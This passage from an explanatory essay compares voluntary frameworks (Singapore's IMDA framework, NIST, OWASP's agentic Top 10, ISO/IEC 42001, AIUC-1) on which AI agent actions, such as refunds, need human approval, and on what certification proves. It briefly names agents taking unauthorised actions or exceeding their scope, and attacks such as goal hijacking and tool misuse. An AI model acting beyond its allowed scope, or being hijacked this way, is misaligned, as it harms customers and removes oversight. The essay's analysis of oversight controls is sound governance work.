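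IMDA also suggests using data analysis to find reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues'. This could single out a careful reviewer. If nine employees approve 99% of refunds and the tenth approves 90%, the tenth may be the only one reading the requests. A manager should check her decisions, or her results on planted test cases, before telling her to approve more. Rewarding rejections would be no better, because employees could then benefit from refusing honest customers.

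### What five voluntary frameworks ask for

A company that wants outside advice on which actions to hold for approval can turn to several voluntary frameworks. In January 2026, Singapore launched IMDA's framework, which offers guidance to organisations that deploy agents (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). The US standards agency NIST began its AI Agent Standards Initiative the following month. OWASP (2025), an open-source security project, publishes the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, a list of security risks. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup, offers a certification for agents called AIUC-1.

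| Framework | Which actions need approval | Who verifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore's framework | High-stakes, irreversible or unusual ones | The company itself |
| NIST's initiative | No list in the launch announcement | No scheme announced at launch |
| OWASP Top 10 | Destructive or high-impact ones, and changes to the agent's goals | The company itself |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The company decides through its own risk process | An accredited certification body |
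| AIUC-1 | No fixed list in public summaries; testers look for actions outside the agent's scope | An auditor and AIUC |

Singapore's framework gives the most specific answer. Its examples of irreversible actions are permanently deleting data, sending communications and making payments. IMDA says checkpoints "can include" these actions, and it accepts that constant oversight is impractical at scale. Applying the list literally would mean a person reviewing every refund and order confirmation at the shop. IMDA also suggests letting users set their own limits, which suits personal agents. A tenant, for example, could require approval for any message to her landlord.

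More than 100 experts contributed to the OWASP list. Its ten risks, as Giskard (2025) lists them, include goal hijacking, tool misuse and the exploitation of people's trust in agents. According to Akto's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026*, the remedies for tool misuse include authorising calls outside the agent's reasoning and requiring extra approval for destructive or high-impact actions. A summary by Aikido, another security company, also includes requiring approval when the agent's goals change. Neither summary settles whether a $180 refund is high-impact, so the shop would still have to estimate the loss itself.

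NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* sets out plans to support industry standards, open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. A shop can't derive an approval rule from the announcement, but NIST promised guidelines in the following months that could eventually provide a basis for one.

### What a certificate shows

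A company can get certified under ISO/IEC 42001 or AIUC-1, which cover different things. Zeltser, a security executive, explains in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that ISO/IEC 42001 concerns the system for managing AI, not how an agent behaves. A shop that assesses risks and assigns responsibility properly could hold that certificate even if its agent often refunds the wrong order.

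AIUC-1 requires outside experts to test at least every three months whether the agent takes unauthorised actions, reaches restricted information or exceeds its intended scope. myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing of tool calls* reproduces this requirement. *AIUC-1 Certification*, by Fin, which sells customer-service agents, says the assessment also covers human review and logging. Auditing firms such as BSI examine the company's policies and operational controls, while AIUC runs the technical tests.

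The certificate's scope may be narrower than a buyer expects. AIUC-1 doesn't define an agent, so the vendor chooses which agent, tools and data flows to certify. If the vendor certified an agent that only answers questions and the shop then connected `issue_refund`, the certificate would not cover refunds. It also doesn't show how many wrong refunds the shop's own reviewers catch. Zeltser advises buyers to ask which model versions and tools the audit covered and to see the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

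AIUC appears to accept the general point. In a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, it recommends documenting a conclusion about each important or high-risk deployment after independent validation. The shop would need the same for its refund desk.

AIUC's business model is a more serious concern because the company writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. Zeltser compares this with credit rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and whose inflated ratings contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents caused insured losses. That gives AIUC a reason to prevent large claims, but much less reason to care about a $180 refund that a customer never pursues.

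The 2025 AI Agent Index, in which academic researchers documented 30 prominent agents, found that most developers share little information about safety, evaluations and effects on society. A developer may test its agent without publishing the results, but a shop can't tell whether it has, so the shop should ask to see the results before it signs a contract.

### Paperwork or a standard of care

A sceptic could argue that voluntary standards mostly produce documents. Zeltser notes that documentation alone can satisfy some of AIUC-1's more judgement-based requirements, and that vendors choose their own auditors, who compete for repeat business. IMDA's case studies have a similar weakness, because companies describe their own controls. Dayos, for example, reports how many requests its agent handles but not how many it gets wrong. No published study seems to show that certified agents make fewer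 harmful mistakes than uncertified ones.

The counterargument is that voluntary standards influence what courts, regulators and customers consider reasonable. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) expects NIST's work on agents to influence procurement requirements and financial supervision. In cybersecurity, a 2018 Ohio statute already gives companies a defence to some data-breach claims if their security programme conforms to a recognised framework such as NIST's. Official standards could also draw on the OWASP list. Nannini and colleagues write that the list appeared too late to shape the working draft of the EU's cybersecurity standard for AI, but that the drafters can now use it.

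Both arguments can be right, because a document that prevents few mistakes may still count in court. Singapore's framework lists payments as an example of an action to hold for approval, so a customer's lawyer could cite it against a shop that paid or refused refunds with no controls. The shop could defend itself well with a record of its limits, its reasons for leaving small refunds unreviewed and the error rates from its samples, and less well with a certificate for the vendor's agent.

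Following common practice may not be enough either. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 American case, two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but the court held the owner liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution. A court could reason the same way about a shop whose agent changes login addresses without sending a code to the old address, even if most competitors' agents do the same.
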